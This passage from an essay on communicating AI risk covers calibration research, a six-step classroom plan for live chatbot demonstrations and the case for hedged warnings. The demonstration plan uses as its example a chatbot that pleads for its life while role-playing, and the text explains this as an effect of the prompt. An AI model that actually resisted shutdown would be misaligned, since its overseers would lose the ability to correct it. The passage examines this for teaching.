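Students also need to know that a chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question. It might give 60% to its answer to one question and 95% to its answer to another, then explain both in the same confident tone. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared these internal probabilities with how confident people were in the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

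The problem is calibration, the match between how confident a statement is and how often such statements turn out to be true. In one study, people became better at judging how accurate AI models' answers were, and at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the explanations were reworded to reflect the models' internal confidence. This is some of the best evidence that stating uncertainty works with AI, although it concerns answers to quiz questions rather than the future of humanity.

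In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a related experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. Overall, they relied on the advice more than on their own first guess. They gave it more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. They gave it less weight when the explanation contained signs that the advice might be poor, so people do respond to signs of doubt if they are shown them.

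A teacher can show the effect of length in a few minutes by giving half the class a one-line wrong answer and the other half a long, fluent version of it, then asking students how confident they are that the answer is right. If the second group is more confident, the students will have seen for themselves that a longer answer can be more convincing even when it is wrong.

### A plan for a live demonstration

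A live conversation with a chatbot can teach an audience a lot, but a single striking reply is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. The plan below makes it harder for the presenter or the chatbot to mislead people. The example topic is whether a chatbot "wants" to avoid being switched off.

| Step | What the presenter does | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for predictions | Has people write down what they expect the chatbot to reply, how likely they think a particular AI disaster is and how worried they feel | The Harvard study asked for risk estimates before a talk, but not for predictions about a chatbot |
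| 2. Show the prompts | Displays every instruction, including any given before the audience arrived | Not as a teaching method |
| 3. Repeat the question | Asks the same thing in five new conversations and counts the different answers | Researchers use it to examine models, but have not tested its effect on audiences |
| 4. Change the framing | Asks the chatbot to play a frightened robot, then asks it plainly whether it has fears | Not with audiences, though telling people different things about a chatbot changes how they rate it |
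| 5. Show a success and a failure | Gives it one task it does well and one it does badly | Partly: in the experiment In-Mind describes, people relied less on advice that showed signs of poor quality |
| 6. Ask what people now believe, and why | Repeats the questions from the first step and asks for reasons | Before-and-after questions are common, but the Harvard study did not ask for reasons |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to follow it and others to watch the same chatbot without the extra steps. A good measure of success would be whether students who later see a new transcript ask what the user typed and how many attempts there were.

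The predictions stop people from deciding afterwards that they knew it all along. They also let a class practise calibration. If students make ten predictions and say they are 80% sure of each, about eight should come true.

The third and fourth steps do most to explain a disturbing reply. If the chatbot pleads for its life while playing a frightened robot and then calmly denies having any fears, the audience can see how much the request affected the answer. The presenter should reveal the request immediately, since someone who leaves early might remember only the pleading. The calm denial doesn't prove the system is safe, because it may only reflect the model's training.

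The fifth step can also mislead people. One success and one failure may suggest that the chatbot fails half the time. It is better to try each task 20 times beforehand and report the results, such as 19 correct answers on one task and 6 on the other. The presenter should run these trials on the day of the presentation, because a failure from last year's model may no longer occur. In-Mind also cites research showing that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so a memorable blunder could leave an audience thinking that AI is too stupid to be dangerous.

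The reasons people give at the end are more informative than the change in their estimates. A student who says "It told me it was scared" has treated the chatbot's words as evidence of a feeling, and the presenter can go back to the fourth step. A student who says "I didn't know it could write a working program" has learned a fact about what AI can do, and may reasonably have become more worried or more hopeful.

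### Does careful hedging lead to inaction?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could object that stating uncertainty so carefully is dangerous. Voters and politicians respond to clear warnings, and if they hear that experts disagree, they may conclude that they can wait. People who profit from delay can exploit every caveat. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC used uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. The finding that expert disagreement never helps a message also supports the objection.

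A person can be unsure how likely a disaster is and still be sure that it is worth preventing. Homeowners insure against fire, although the chance of one in any given year is far below 5%. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, yet 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. A communicator can report both facts accurately and give people a reason to act by saying, "Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but most want more work on preventing it."

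Overstatement can also damage trust later. In the vaccine experiments, people who had heard confident claims lost more trust when the evidence changed. Audiences could likewise lose trust in a campaigner who says disaster is certain within three years if it doesn't happen, or in a company that calls its model completely safe and then has an incident.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, because nobody has shown that a hedged warning about AI moves people to act as much as a blunt one. In Roniger's experiment, the article that appealed only to fear drew the most support for a pause in AI development, even though readers found it less credible. A campaigner who wants a pause may therefore have to accept less support to be accurate.
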